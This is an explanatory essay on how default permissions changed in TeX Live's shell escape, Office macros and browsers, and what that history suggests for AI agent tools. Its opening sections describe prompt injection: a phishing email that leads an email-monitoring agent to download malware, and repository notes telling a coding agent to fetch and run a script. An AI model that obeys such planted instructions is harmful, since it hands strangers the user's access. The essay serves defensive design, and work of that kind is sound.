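# What changes to default permissions in TeX, Office and web browsers suggest for AI agent tools

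## What a default permission is and who sets it

A default permission is what a program allows when neither its user nor an administrator has chosen a setting. It matters most in software that opens other people's work, because documents, web pages and code often contain instructions as well as text. For example, a stranger's paper written in TeX, a typesetting system popular with mathematicians and physicists, might contain a command to run another program. A spreadsheet from an unknown sender might contain a macro, which is a program stored inside an Office document. A web page might contain scripts that start as soon as it loads. A developer might point an AI coding agent at a repository, which is a project's folder of code and notes, and one of the notes might contain an instruction to download a script and run it.

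None of these people wrote the instructions in the file, and probably none of them has read them. The software's makers had to decide long before the file arrived whether the software would follow such instructions or ignore them. If it followed them all, a stranger would have the same access to the machine as the user. Ignoring them all would be simple, but it would break a lot of legitimate work, since authors use them to convert figures, fill in invoices and install what a project needs.

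Most makers settle somewhere in between. An unconfigured browser, for instance, runs a page's scripts, but its same-origin policy stops a script from one origin (roughly, one site) from reading content from another. Some programs use an allowlist, which is a list of the only programs, places or actions they permit. TeX's restricted shell escape, for example, lets a document run only the few commands on such a list. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files and networks a program can reach, so an agent whose sandbox covers one project folder cannot open tax returns in another folder. An approval prompt asks the user to allow one action before it runs, for example by showing a command above Yes and No buttons. An override is any way for a user, an administrator or an author to get more access than the default gives, such as the button that turns on macros in an Office document.

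### How an agent acts, and how text can misdirect it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows the programmer Simon Willison and defines an AI agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent tool is a function the agent can call with a defined set of arguments, for example to write a file, search the web or run a command.

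Their worked example is a request to record next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent program, which they call the runtime, first assembles a long text from standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, and stored facts such as the user's location. It sends this text to the model, which replies only with text, structured to name a tool and supply its arguments. The runtime parses the reply and runs the tool. If the tool needs to write a file or start another program, it sends a request to the operating system, which checks whether the user account behind the request has the necessary rights. The runtime adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

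The model never accesses the disk directly. A default permission for an agent is a rule that determines whether the runtime, after parsing a tool call, runs it, refuses it or shows the user an approval prompt. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier model makes the choice in the user's place.

Pirch and colleagues compare the runtime to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and hardware, and the model to an untrusted user. The real operating system gives little protection when the agent runs under the account of the person using it, because the agent can then delete anything that person can. Written advice to the model gives even less protection. The agents they examined are open, extensible assistants in the style of OpenClaw, which users run on their own machines. These assistants keep instructions in text files that the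 runtime feeds to the model. The files usually include some security guidance, but text that arrives later can undo its effect. A check must be outside the model's input to restrict a tool call regardless of what that input contains.

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or tool result that is meant to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. The agent's loop makes this possible because a fetched web page enters the same list of messages as the user's request. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries, describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attack works without a flaw in the mail program or a click from the recipient.

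A runtime cannot simply discard every instruction that comes from outside, though, because some of them help the user. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who asks an agent to summarise issue 745 on GitLab, a site where developers track work on their code. The agent opens the page, finds that the issue depends on another one, and summarises both, which serves the user better. Tool documentation is also meant to change what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a welcome adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Browsers have information about where scripts come from, since most load from explicit addresses, but the source of an instruction in an agent's context is much harder to establish.

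### Fail-safe defaults and "secure by default"

The general problem is much older than agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, the default is no access, and the designer specifies the conditions under which the system grants it.

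They argue for this by considering what happens after a mistake, since the designers of a large system will fail to think some things through. If a rule lists what documents may do and leaves out a harmless command, a legitimate document fails, its author complains, and the maker finds the error within days. If the rule instead lists what documents may not do and leaves out a dangerous command, every document still works, so nobody has reason to look, and the first person to find the gap may be an attacker. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

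Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and another principle on their list limits how strictly a designer can apply fail-safe defaults. Protection, they wrote, has to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. If a default refuses too much, people look for an override. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci disputes security designers' usual reading of the principle, that denying access is always the safe choice, and argues that it may no longer be enough in an era of connected cars and planes. The 1975 rule suits documents better than aircraft, because a refusal at the wrong moment in an aircraft can do harm, while in a document it more often wastes someone's afternoon.

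Allowlists can also permit too much. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that an incomplete or outdated list may let an agent run commands its operators never meant to allow. They add that a runtime that checks permissions only at start-up may keep applying an approval that is no longer valid.

Government agencies now prefer the phrase "secure by default", which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other agencies defined in April 2023 in CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. A product meets the definition if it withstands the prevalent methods of attack "out of the box", at no extra charge and without further steps by its users. It should also make customers acutely aware that they take on risk when they depart from the safe setting. Saltzer and Schroeder prescribed a method, starting with no permissions and adding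 them, whereas CISA's definition specifies a result, so a product that permits a great deal could still meet it as long as the common attacks fail.

The same agencies want to replace the hardening guide, a manual for making a product more secure after purchase, with a "loosening guide". This would start from strict settings and explain the risks of relaxing them. The agencies are also wary of adding settings, because each one gives users more to think about. Ideally, they write, the most secure choice would be built into the product, with no setting to change.

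The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use the heading "Secure by default" differently for agents. They advise that an agent should stop in uncertain situations and pass the matter to a human reviewer. The protection is only as good as the reviewer's decisions. A reviewer with approval fatigue, the habit of accepting approval prompts without reading them, in effect allows every request.

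### Vendor, administrator, user and author

Four parties can set a permission. The vendor, which is whoever makes and distributes the program, from Microsoft to a group of volunteers, sets the default. An administrator sets rules for an organisation's machines and can often remove choices from their users. The user picks a setting or answers a prompt. The author of the content can sometimes set permissions too. For instance, a website's owner decides which outside scripts a page includes and can block the rest with a Content Security Policy, a set of rules for the browser. Letting an author narrow permissions in this way does little harm, but letting an author widen them is risky because the author may be an attacker, who could then override the restrictions.

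Christodorescu and colleagues describe how, on Android phones, the makers of the operating system define a set of permissions, the developer of an app selects from them, and the user sees the selection at installation. This works because an app generally does a fixed set of jobs, and anyone can inspect its code to see whether it needs the permissions it requests. An agent has no equivalent of the app developer. If the user asks it to comment on GitLab issue 745, it needs to reach that issue and write in the comment box, but it needs nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary, it needs different permissions. Nobody knows which permissions a task needs until the user states it, but the vendor must choose a default before then, and a default that allows every request will give the agent more access than most requests need.

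When few people change a setting, the vendor's choice matters more than anyone else's. The October 2023 edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* observes that a configurable setting must have some value until users configure it. If one user in twenty changes it, the vendor has decided for the other nineteen. The argument depends on how many people change such settings, which is uncertain. In the April edition, CISA and its partners said that organisations commonly leave their devices insecure because they don't know hardening guides exist, but they gave no figure. The October edition supports their claim by noting that some guides are hard to find, while others assume long experience in security or require the customer to write software. If customers had to secure the products themselves, millions of them would each repeat work that a few manufacturers could do once.

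Vendors also have a motive to set permissive defaults. According to CISA, manufacturers often pick defaults that make it easier for customers to use the features they want, which exposes every customer who never needed those features. The October edition also applies to makers of AI systems, although it says some practices may need modification for those systems.

### What to ask of each case

Because TeX, Office, browsers and agents differ so much, a comparison has to ask the same questions about each: what the program allowed before the change, what forced its makers to reconsider, who made the decision, who objected, and what the objectors stood to lose. One company can change its own product when it chooses, while a rule of the web needs several browser makers to go along with it. Saltzer and Schroeder counted it as a virtue that people notice a refusal quickly, but people also complain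 about the refusals they notice. A firm whose accounts run on macros has more at stake than a reader who never opens one.

The remaining overrides matter nearly as much as the default, since a strict setting protects few people if everyone clicks past it. Measurements taken after the change also matter, whether of attacks, broken documents or the number of users who switched the old behaviour back on. Without any such measurements, a vendor can hardly claim that the change worked.

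Some of the changes reduced access and others increased it. Microsoft reduced it by blocking macros in files from the internet, whereas TeX Live, a widely used distribution of TeX, went from letting a document run no commands to letting it run a few. In August 2026, Claude Code moved from approval prompts to an automatic check, called auto mode. The effect depends on the user, because auto mode removes a check for developers who read every prompt but adds one for those who accepted them all unread.

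## TeX and the short list of commands a document may run

A TeX document can run other programs through a feature called shell escape. The command \write followed by a number usually saves text to a file, such as the headings for a table of contents, but TeX passes the text after \write18 to the operating system, which runs it as a command with the user's rights. Authors use this to sort an index, plot a graph or convert a figure without leaving the document.

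TeX Live has three settings for shell escape. When it is off, \write18 runs nothing. When it is fully on, a document can run any command that the user could. When it is restricted, a document can run only the commands on an allowlist in TeX Live's configuration file. A user can turn shell escape fully on for a single run by adding -shell-escape to the command that starts TeX.

The restricted setting is now the default, and in TeX Live it replaced a stricter one. In *epstopdf.sty 2008 vs 2009*, a thread on the TeX Live mailing list, Karl Berry (2009) wrote that as far as he knew, neither TeX Live, nor the web2c code underneath it, nor the older distribution teTeX had ever enabled \write18 by default. MacTeX, the version for Apple computers, had enabled it, and Berry did not know about MiKTeX, the usual distribution on Windows.

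The maintainers decided to relax the default in 2009 so that documents could convert figures automatically. Many authors kept their figures as Encapsulated PostScript (EPS) files, which pdfTeX, the standard program for turning TeX documents into PDFs, cannot include directly. A program called epstopdf converts them, but a document could start it only if the user had turned shell escape fully on, which let the document run any command. Berry, one of TeX Live's maintainers, called epstopdf "the whole impetus for this feature".

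### The attempt of 2009

The test version released in July 2009 allowed 25 programs: figure converters, a plotting program, tools for bibliographies and indexes, and several versions of TeX. The maintainers acknowledged in a comment in the configuration file that the restricted setting was "not fully secure either", but they had turned it on for everything except plain TeX because they considered it very useful.

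On 17 July, Heiko Oberdiek (2009) objected in *Security issues for restricted shell escape* that restricted shell escape was hardly better than the full setting, because many of the 25 listed programs could start any other program. For instance, a document could run one of the listed versions of TeX and give that second copy full shell escape. Oberdiek had already closed some holes in pdfcrop, a listed program that trims the margins of PDFs, but pdfcrop still let its caller choose which other programs it used. This kind of allowlist checks the name of the program a document asks for but doesn't control what that program does next.

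Berry continued with the change, and in mid-August he wanted it "emblazoned in many announcements", since administrators who needed "maximum paranoia" would have to switch the feature off. He proposed an installer option for this, set by default to allow the listed commands. The installer would offer no way to turn on full shell escape.

Oberdiek replied within hours that nobody needed "maximum" paranoia to expect a restricted mode not to run arbitrary programs. He thought the mode had to prevent an attacker from saving a malicious program under a listed name and having TeX run it. Someone also had to check, before a program joined the list, that it could not run arbitrary commands. The listed programs also had to be limited in where they could write files. By default, TeX Live let TeX itself write only to the working folder and the folders inside it, but most of the other programs did not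 apply that limit.

Berry answered the next day that he was "thoroughly discouraged" and doubted that anyone could solve all of this soon, "or probably ever". Oberdiek had suggested having TeX inspect the options that a document passed to each program, which Berry thought difficult and not especially secure. He thought the only feasible approach was a wrapper, a small program that starts the real one in some restricted form, but he was not going to write wrappers just before a release. Instead he cut the list, removing the versions of TeX that he had missed in an earlier round, dvips (which turns TeX output into PostScript), pygmentize (which colours program code) and several others. He wrote that they would be nice to have, but that it was best to start with too few. He kept epstopdf because he saw no point in having the feature without it.

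The problem of where programs could write came back in October, and on the 13th the maintainers removed nearly every program from the list, including epstopdf. The next day, in *Automatic eps conversion stopped working*, Norbert Preining (2009) explained to a tester that epstopdf could write anywhere, so allowing it bypassed TeX's own limit on where files could be written. The blog post *no restricted write18 just yet* (2009) told users about the removal and said that MiKTeX 2.8, which also had the feature, would probably make the same change.

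Within two days the developers seemed to have a solution. In *Status of restricted \write18 and epstopdf conversion*, Manuel Pégourié-Gonnard (2009) announced repstopdf, a restricted version of epstopdf. It checked all its options, ran only one other program, the converter Ghostscript in its safe mode, and had stricter rules for output files than TeX. The other two programs on the list, kpsewhich and fc-match, only look up files and fonts, and Pégourié-Gonnard considered them obviously safe. He expected this list to be final for the release and hoped that automatic conversion was back "without security issues".

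It lasted less than a week. Testers, including Alexander Cherepanov, kept finding ways around the checks. Pégourié-Gonnard concluded that it was nearly impossible to catch every character that someone could abuse in a shell command, especially on Windows, and that repstopdf should start Ghostscript without going through a shell. Then, on 20 October, he reported a fault he had just found in TeX's own code for handling quotation marks in commands on Unix. Repairing it meant recompiling everything. TeX Live 2009 would ship with restricted shell escape switched off. A few days later, Berry wrote that trying to fix security problems in a hurry had not been a good idea, and the maintainers removed the feature from the documentation.

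In November, when users asked about turning on restricted mode by hand, Pégourié-Gonnard warned them that on Unix the "so-called 'restricted'" mode was then "not restricted at all". He recommended full shell escape instead, but only for trusted documents.

Three months of public testing had revealed faults in the programs on the list, in the places where those programs could write, and in the code that enforced the list. A better choice of programs would have dealt with the first two kinds of fault but not the third.

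### Document or program?

The argument continued after the decision. Early on 27 October, Cherepanov posted an example in which TeX overwrote a sensitive file without running any command. Preining lost patience and wrote that trusting a stranger's TeX file was like trusting a stranger's shell script and running it, and that the developers could not prevent every way for users to hurt themselves. Cherepanov replied twenty minutes later that he had no problem with this, as long as somebody wrote it "in big letters". The restricted mode and the limit on writing gave people the impression that TeX was safe.

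Philipp Stephani rejected the comparison. He thought people had once regarded TeX files as documents, and he asked whether anyone really wanted TeX viruses like the macro viruses of Word 95. Pégourié-Gonnard agreed. He said TeX was supposed to be a document processor, and its documentation strongly suggested that it could not run arbitrary commands, which was why \write18 had been off for all those years. But his practical view was close to Preining's. He saw little point in forbidding TeX to write to particular places, because nobody could guess the location of every file that mattered. He thought the only real protection was to process an untrusted document in its own folder.

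Preining's one strong piece of evidence was that TeX had been able to write files for years and nobody had complained or reported a virus. He advised against overestimating the problem, and Will Robertson replied "Hear, hear". The developers also had a stake in the outcome, because they were trying to finish a release as each new example arrived.

Philip Taylor argued that TeX should never pass commands to the operating system. He wanted anyone who needed that to have to start a different program, perhaps called uberTeX, so that nobody could run a malicious document's commands without a "conscious decision". Pégourié-Gonnard replied that typing -shell-escape already came close to this. Taylor feared that an installer might make that option the default, giving users who typed plain "TeX" full access they hadn't asked for.

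Pégourié-Gonnard told him that was never the plan. The default would have covered only a few carefully checked commands, and TeX already started some helper programs, such as the scripts that generate missing fonts. Taylor then asked whether a Trojan might pose as one of the listed commands, which was also the first of Oberdiek's worries. Pégourié-Gonnard preferred to discuss it after the release.

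Taylor's rule has a drawback that he did not dwell on. An author with one EPS figure has to make a conscious decision to allow every command, and after the tenth such document is probably making it out of habit. The restricted list would have spared the author that decision, but the author would have had to rely on the maintainers' judgement of every program on it.

### What a document can do without running a command

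Stephen Checkoway, Hovav Shacham and Eric Rescorla wrote in *Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?* (2010) that people generally assumed it was safe to process an untrusted TeX file. This supported what Stephani and Pégourié-Gonnard had claimed about users' beliefs a year earlier. Some web pages that recommended TeX over Word even listed the absence of macro viruses as an advantage.

The three researchers then showed that the assumption was wrong, using only TeX's ability to read and write files, without \write18. On Windows XP they built a virus that spread through MiKTeX, which at the time had no internal limit on where a document could write. When a user compiled an infected document, it left a script where Windows would run it at the user's next login. The script then copied the virus into the user's other TeX documents. This virus did nothing else, but the same method could have downloaded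 and run any program. Keith McMillan had already designed a TeX virus for a master's thesis in 1994, before the argument on the mailing list.

On Unix, the limit on writing files made such attacks much harder, and the main danger was that a document could read private files. Checkoway and his colleagues tried this on websites that compile visitors' LaTeX (the most common form of TeX) and send back the result. Many of the sites tried to filter out dangerous commands, but most of these filters failed. A TeX document can change TeX's syntax partway through, so there are many ways to write the same command, and a filter has to catch them all. Five of the six sites that accepted whole documents were open to almost every attack the researchers tried.

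None of the attempts to read files worked on the sixth service, ScribTeX. Its operators had turned on an optional TeX setting that limits which files a document can read, and they ran TeX in an operating-system "jail", a sandbox that held only the files TeX needed. Another service, MathTran, did best. Its developers had rewritten the basic version of TeX to accept only typesetting commands, which is suitable for a site that displays equations but would be of little use for writing a thesis. For TeX in general, Checkoway and colleagues favoured the sandbox because it doesn't depend on the details of TeX.

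In MiKTeX in 2010, blocking every \write18 command by default would have given little protection, because a document could still write files that made Windows run a command later. The allowlist mattered much more in TeX Live, which limited where documents could write and so prevented much of this.

### The return in 2010

TeX Live 2010 brought back the restricted mode, this time enabled by default. Berry announced in *TeX Live 2010 news*, an article for the TeX Users Group's journal, that pdfTeX would now convert EPS figures automatically and that documents could run "a very few external commands", among them epstopdf, makeindex and bibtex. He added that the maintainers "sincerely hope and believe" they had worked out the bugs.

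They had also altered some of the programs to fit the list. By default, BibTeX, which builds bibliographies, and Makeindex, which builds indexes, could no longer write their output to an arbitrary folder, the same restriction that TeX had. Berry said the purpose was to make them suitable for restricted shell escape. Anyone who relied on the old behaviour could restore it with a setting. So they tightened two defaults while loosening one, which made BibTeX safer even for users who never ran \write18.

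The installer also included the option Berry had proposed in 2009, so a user could choose during installation to forbid all commands, or change the configuration file afterwards. An author could turn off automatic conversion separately, with one line at the top of a document that stopped the conversion package from loading. The package's default options were meant to keep it from overwriting a PDF that someone had made by hand.

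### Sixteen years of upkeep

Once the list existed, other developers wanted their programs on it. In *requirements for addition in shell_escape_commands*, Élie Roux (2015) asked about adding Gregorio, a program that typesets Gregorian chant. He was advised that a program should use TeX Live's file library to check whether it may read or write a file before doing so, and that a wrapper might be enough if the program could not easily include that library. According to TeX Live's change log (2026), Gregorio was added to the list in time for the 2016 release.

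In February 2016, in *running tex and lua under restricted shell escape*, David Carlisle agreed with another developer that texlua must stay off the list because it is an interpreter, which runs any script it is given, and its scripts have unrestricted access. Allow-rules for AI coding agents raise the same problem when they include interpreters such as Python.

The most embarrassing entry was mpost, which runs the drawing program MetaPost. It was on the test list of July 2009 and on the default list in 2016, when it was found that a document could use it to run any program. Oberdiek had raised this objection seven years earlier. Andrej Nemec (2017) recorded the flaw in *CVE-2016-10243 texlive*, on the bug tracker of the Linux company Red Hat. The version number given for the fix in Canonical's *CVE-2016-10243* (2017) suggests that TeX Live's maintainers removed mpost from the list at the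 end of November 2016.

The new default took longer to reach users. Many people get TeX Live from their Linux distribution, which has its own copy of the configuration file. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, published its notice in May 2017 and fixed two older releases, but not two others that it no longer supported. Red Hat closed its own report after two days and marked it as something it would not fix.

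Removing mpost broke documents that drew their figures with it. The developers soon gave the program a restricted mode, and in May 2017 Hironobu Yamashita asked them to put that version on the list (*Add rmpost in shell_escape_commands ??*). Berry added it in December 2018, remarking that he "did not do any serious testing". Later additions received more scrutiny. When Berry (2023) added two scripts for the memoize package, which saves finished parts of a document for reuse, he noted that members of TeX Live's private security list had analysed them first.

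#### The LuaTeX flaw

The worst failure was in the code that enforced the list. LuaTeX is a version of TeX in which documents can contain scripts in the programming language Lua. From March 2017 until the spring of 2023, such a script could run any command, even if the user had turned shell escape off (CVE-2023-32700). According to Max Chernoff's notice on the TeX Users Group's site (2023), the code that compared commands with the allowlist was itself in Lua, so a document's own Lua code could bypass it and call the unrestricted function directly. The fix moved the check into C, where documents could not access it.

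Every TeX Live release from 2017 to 2022 had the flaw, as did the first version of the 2023 release. The maintainers published a corrected LuaTeX on 2 May 2023, in what Chernoff called a rare mid-year upgrade. He had discovered the flaw and judged it serious because it defeated the protections of the second most popular version of TeX. But he thought the practical impact was fairly low, because people rarely compile TeX files from sources they don't trust, most online services run TeX in a sandbox, and he knew of no attack in the wild.

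This is about as close as the record comes to settling the 2009 dispute. For six years the restriction gave no protection in LuaTeX, and apparently nobody exploited this, as Preining would have predicted. But Chernoff also wrote that users typically assume compiling an unknown TeX document is as safe as opening an unknown PDF, so an attacker could easily have persuaded one to compile a malicious document. The lack of known attacks therefore doesn't show that the danger was small, or what would happen if TeX users became a more tempting target.

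The same update also turned off network access by default in LuaTeX. Since 2008, documents had been able to use the network unless the user disabled it. Chernoff thought this should change because the feature was dangerous, unexpected and rarely used, although the manual had always documented it and he did not consider it a vulnerability in the strict sense. The change broke one version of ConTeXt, another TeX-based system, and TeX Live shipped a fix with the update. Chernoff thought the change was probably not worth the breakage for Linux distributions that still carried older releases.

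#### extractbb and latexminted

In June 2024, Berry removed extractbb, a small program that finds the dimensions of an image, after it had been on the list for years. Berry (2024), in *no extractbb in restricted mode*, commented that it "can be exploited". It was one mode of a larger program, which could run other commands if a document gave it the right option. Two days later Berry put it back behind a wrapper by Chernoff that made it behave only as the harmless tool. Berry had called this approach the only feasible one in 2009. Chernoff wrote in the wrapper that it could adjust a program's paths and arguments but could not make an arbitrary program safe.

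The addition that probably mattered most to ordinary users came in September of that year. The package minted, which is popular in computer science, prints program code in colour. It relied on pygmentize, one of the programs that Berry had cut in August 2009. Because the list excluded pygmentize, anyone who used minted had to turn on full shell escape, the loosest setting, which let every other command in the document run as well. In *latexminted is safe for shell_escape_commands*, Berry (2024) added a new program, latexminted, to the list after several security reviews, though the note's heading qualifies the claim of safety with "as far as we know".

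The TeX Users Group's *TeX Live 2025* reported that minted documents no longer needed unrestricted shell escape. In *Typesetting program code in LaTeX*, an April 2025 exchange on a mailing list for Mac users, Luís Sequeira described how the old requirement affected his teaching. He used minted for his own work, but his students had school computers on which installing or changing software was difficult or impossible. The only alternative he could find produced "downright ugly" output. Another member told him that the new version worked under the default setting.

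One of Oberdiek's conditions remains partly unmet, because the list names programs without giving their locations on disk. In principle, a malicious program could take a listed name. In February 2024 Zdenek Wagner told the mailing list that he had turned shell escape off for this reason, and that files that depended on it would not work on his computers. Joseph Wright (2024), in *texlua-based tool and restricted shell escape*, replied that this was of course Wagner's choice.

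### The list in 2026, and Overleaf's container

TeX Live's successive changes add up to a list of 13 programs, and the same 13 appear in *ConTeXt Packaging Scripts*, a set of files in the main TeX archive in 2026. Ten of them are two versions of BibTeX, Makeindex, repstopdf, the restricted MetaPost, extractbb, Gregorio, latexminted and the two memoize scripts. The other three look up files or report information about the system. The release notes in *TeX Live 2026 released* (2026) mention no change to the list.

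The configuration file now includes the conditions for adding a program to the list. In Berry's (2025) revision of that file, a program must either write no files or obey limits at least as strict as TeX's own. It must also have no feature for starting arbitrary other programs, no known exploitable bugs, and a practical reason to be called from TeX. The maintainers describe the listed programs as "as safe as any we know", a modest claim that is sensible after mpost and extractbb.

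The 2026 release removed another protection by disabling the setting that limited which files TeX could read, so TeX itself now allows all of them. The maintainers wrote in the change log that, as far as anyone knew, no value except "any" had ever been useful. But ScribTeX's operators had found the restriction useful in 2010, alongside their sandbox. A service that wants to stop documents from reading private files must now rely on its sandbox alone.

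Although ConTeXt is part of TeX Live, its documents can run any program by default. In the packaging scripts, its copy of the list of allowed commands carries a warning that the list is a convenience and not a security feature. Users need an external sandbox to compile untrusted ConTeXt documents safely. This is roughly the position Preining took in 2009, with the prominent warning that Cherepanov asked for.

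Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor with more than 25 million users, does the same thing on a much larger scale, but supplies the sandbox itself. Chernoff reported in 2023 that Overleaf compiled each document in its own container, a sealed-off environment with separate files, and destroyed the container afterwards. Full shell escape was on by default inside the container. The LuaTeX flaw hardly mattered there, because Overleaf already let documents do everything the flaw made possible. An attacker could run commands only inside the container, and only until it was destroyed.

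Berry had dismissed this kind of solution in 2009, when he asked how anyone could restrict epstopdf and added that chroot, an older way to confine a program to one part of the disk, was "obviously" impossible. His objection was reasonable for TeX Live, which has to run on many kinds of computers that its maintainers do not control, among files they know nothing about. But Overleaf owns its compile servers and decides what is on them. Organisations that host Overleaf's software themselves also get each year's TeX Live as a ready-made container image, according to Overleaf's *TeX Live 2026 is now available* (2026).

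Even in a container, a document's commands can presumably read or change other files in the same project while it compiles, and those may include a co-author's unpublished chapter. The commands cannot reach the author's own computer. If the author downloads the project and compiles it there, the restricted setting applies again and any command that isn't one of the 13 allowed programs fails. The quickest fix is to add -shell-escape.

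## Office macros before 2022 and the warnings users could dismiss

Microsoft Office's macro settings were much cruder than TeX Live's short list of permitted programs. They only determined whether macros ran at all, and a macro that ran could "take any action that the user can take", in the words of a Microsoft security bulletin for Word. According to Safari Books Online's *Set Macro Security*, a user could decide whether to trust a workbook but could not stop a trusted workbook's macros from erasing files or changing the Windows registry.

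Businesses wanted that power. Macros could automate routine tasks, connect several Office programs and bring in data from a company's own systems, as Microsoft's *5-Minute Security Advisor* explained in 2002. A company could also use them to stop staff from printing confidential documents by mistake, because Office ran a macro in place of a menu command with the same name (Paul Ducklin, *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*, 2022). Macros were written in a form of BASIC, a language designed to be easy to learn. They also travelled inside the document, so an accounts clerk could write one and colleagues could use it without installing anything. These conveniences also helped virus writers.

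### Concept, 1995

In December 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote two macro viruses, one for Word and one for Excel, to show that they were possible. Concept, the first macro virus to spread among ordinary users, appeared the following summer and soon became the most widespread virus ever, according to Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999).

The Concept virus spread through a normal feature of Word rather than a flaw. Sarah Gordon explained in *What a (Winword.)Concept* that whenever Word opened a document, it looked for a macro named AutoOpen and ran it without asking or alerting the user. Concept's AutoOpen macro first checked whether the computer already had the virus. If not, it copied four macros into NORMAL.DOT, the template on which Word bases new documents. One of them replaced the Save As command, so every document the user saved with that command received a copy of the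 virus. The only sign of infection was a small box containing the number 1. Concept's PayLoad macro, which contained the remark "That's enough to prove my point", never ran.

The Concept virus did little harm beyond making some documents hard to save, but Gordon thought it would be trivial to make its PayLoad macro do something worse. That September, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* revealed that Microsoft had been spreading the virus on a CD-ROM it sent to hardware makers for testing Windows 95. Michael Hebert, a Microsoft product manager, called the virus "in a sense, a wake-up call". The company reported that fewer than 0.5% of Word users who called for help mentioned the virus.

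### A question before the document opened

Microsoft first released a free tool, ScanProt, which removed the Concept macro virus and warned users when they opened any file containing macros. Microsoft then built the warning into Word 95 from version 7.0a, according to its *WD: Frequently Asked Questions About Word Macro Viruses*. The warning is therefore slightly older than Word 97, with which it is often associated.

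In Word 97, the macro warning was on by default. Microsoft's *WD97: No Macro Warning Opening File in Template Folder* reproduces the text, which cautioned that some macros "may contain viruses that could harm your computer". Users were instructed to click Enable Macros if they were sure the document came from a trusted source, and Disable Macros otherwise. They could not see the document until they chose. Clicking Enable Macros let every macro in the file run without restriction.

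Many of these warnings appeared for harmless files, and some appeared for files with no macros at all. Microsoft's *WD97: Macro Virus Warning Shows When No Macros Exist in File* acknowledged that when a user deleted a document's macros, Word left some of their storage behind and later treated it as macros. Microsoft also answered a frequently asked question from a user who never shared or downloaded files and was tired of the constant prompts. It explained which box to untick to stop them permanently, but advised against it.

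Word also showed no warning for files in the user's template folders, on the assumption that users knew what they had put there. This was convenient for people with their own templates, but it also exempted the folder that usually held NORMAL.DOT, the file the Concept virus infected.

In March 1999, the Melissa virus spread by email in a Word document from someone the recipient knew. If the recipient let the macros run, the virus sent itself to the first 50 entries in the recipient's Outlook address book and switched off Word 97's macro warning. David L. Smith, who wrote the virus, later acknowledged in a plea agreement that it had caused more than $80 million in damage.

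### Signatures and the strict years, 1999 to 2006

Microsoft (1999) described a default that would have stopped Melissa in a white paper on Office 2000 published that same month. Word 2000 silently disabled every macro without a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that identifies the signer and reveals any later change to the code. Microsoft removed the warning to protect users who "carelessly dismiss" it by clicking Enable Macros.

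Office 2000 introduced a macro security setting with three levels, High, Medium and Low. At High, if a signed macro came from someone the user had not yet trusted, Word showed the signer's certificate, and the user could enable the macro only after ticking a box to trust everything from that signer in future. At Medium, users chose whether to enable macros in each file, much as in Word 97. At Low, all macros ran without a warning. Microsoft set Word to High by default because most macro viruses spread through Word documents. A 2002 Microsoft article gives Medium as the default for Office 2000, probably referring to the programs other than Word.

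Microsoft hoped authors would sign all legitimate macros, so that users would hardly ever see a warning. But a certificate from a recognised authority cost money and expired after a year. Authors could make their own certificates for free with a tool in Office, but other people's computers would not accept them. Microsoft warned that some users would find their old macros no longer ran. Nobody could sign macros in Excel's older XLM language, and Excel could not fully disable them. At the High level it therefore refused to open workbooks that contained them, and some add-ins Microsoft supplied with Excel still used XLM.

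Microsoft extended the strict default anyway. High was the default in Office XP, released in May 2001, and every Office 2003 program started at High, according to the University of Houston's *How do I disable Macros in Microsoft Office?*. Office 2003 also added a Very High level, under which even signed macros ran only from a trusted folder, but users or administrators had to select it.

The only override left was to lower the security level for every document, and users had plenty of instructions for doing that. According to Microsoft's *You receive an error message when you open a workbook*, when Excel 2003 refused to open a workbook with XLM macros, its error message included instructions to go to the Security box and click Medium. Intel's *Early Power Estimator User Guide* (2021) still listed equivalent steps for Excel 2003 users who wanted to run Intel's spreadsheet: choose Medium, reopen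 the file and click Enable Macros. None of the steps returned the setting to High afterwards.

As with minted in TeX, a user who needed macros in one workbook ended up with a weaker setting for all of them. Administrators often made the same choice for whole organisations. Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* says that before 2007 most IT professionals had compromised by letting their staff decide whether to run macros. Most staff dismissed the warning to get on with their work, whether the file came from a colleague or a stranger.

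### The message bar and Enable Content

Office 2007 replaced the question about macros with a bar across the top of the document. The document opened with its untrusted macros switched off, and the user could read and edit it without answering anything. To run the macros, the user clicked the bar, read an explanation of the risk and chose to enable them. In slides about the new design, Microsoft advised against starting with a "hard question", since people might not need the macro.

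The Office 2007 default was looser than Office 2003's. Microsoft's table for administrators matches the unconfigured 2007 settings with Medium in Office 2003, because users could again enable an unsigned macro from within the document. The new bar was still an improvement for the many organisations that had already moved to Medium, because their staff no longer had to decide before seeing the file, and macros stayed off if they did nothing.

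Microsoft also introduced Trusted Locations, folders where documents can run macros without a warning. A company could put its invoice templates in one to avoid the prompts. Office did not allow certain risky folders to become trusted, including the one where Outlook temporarily stores attachments.

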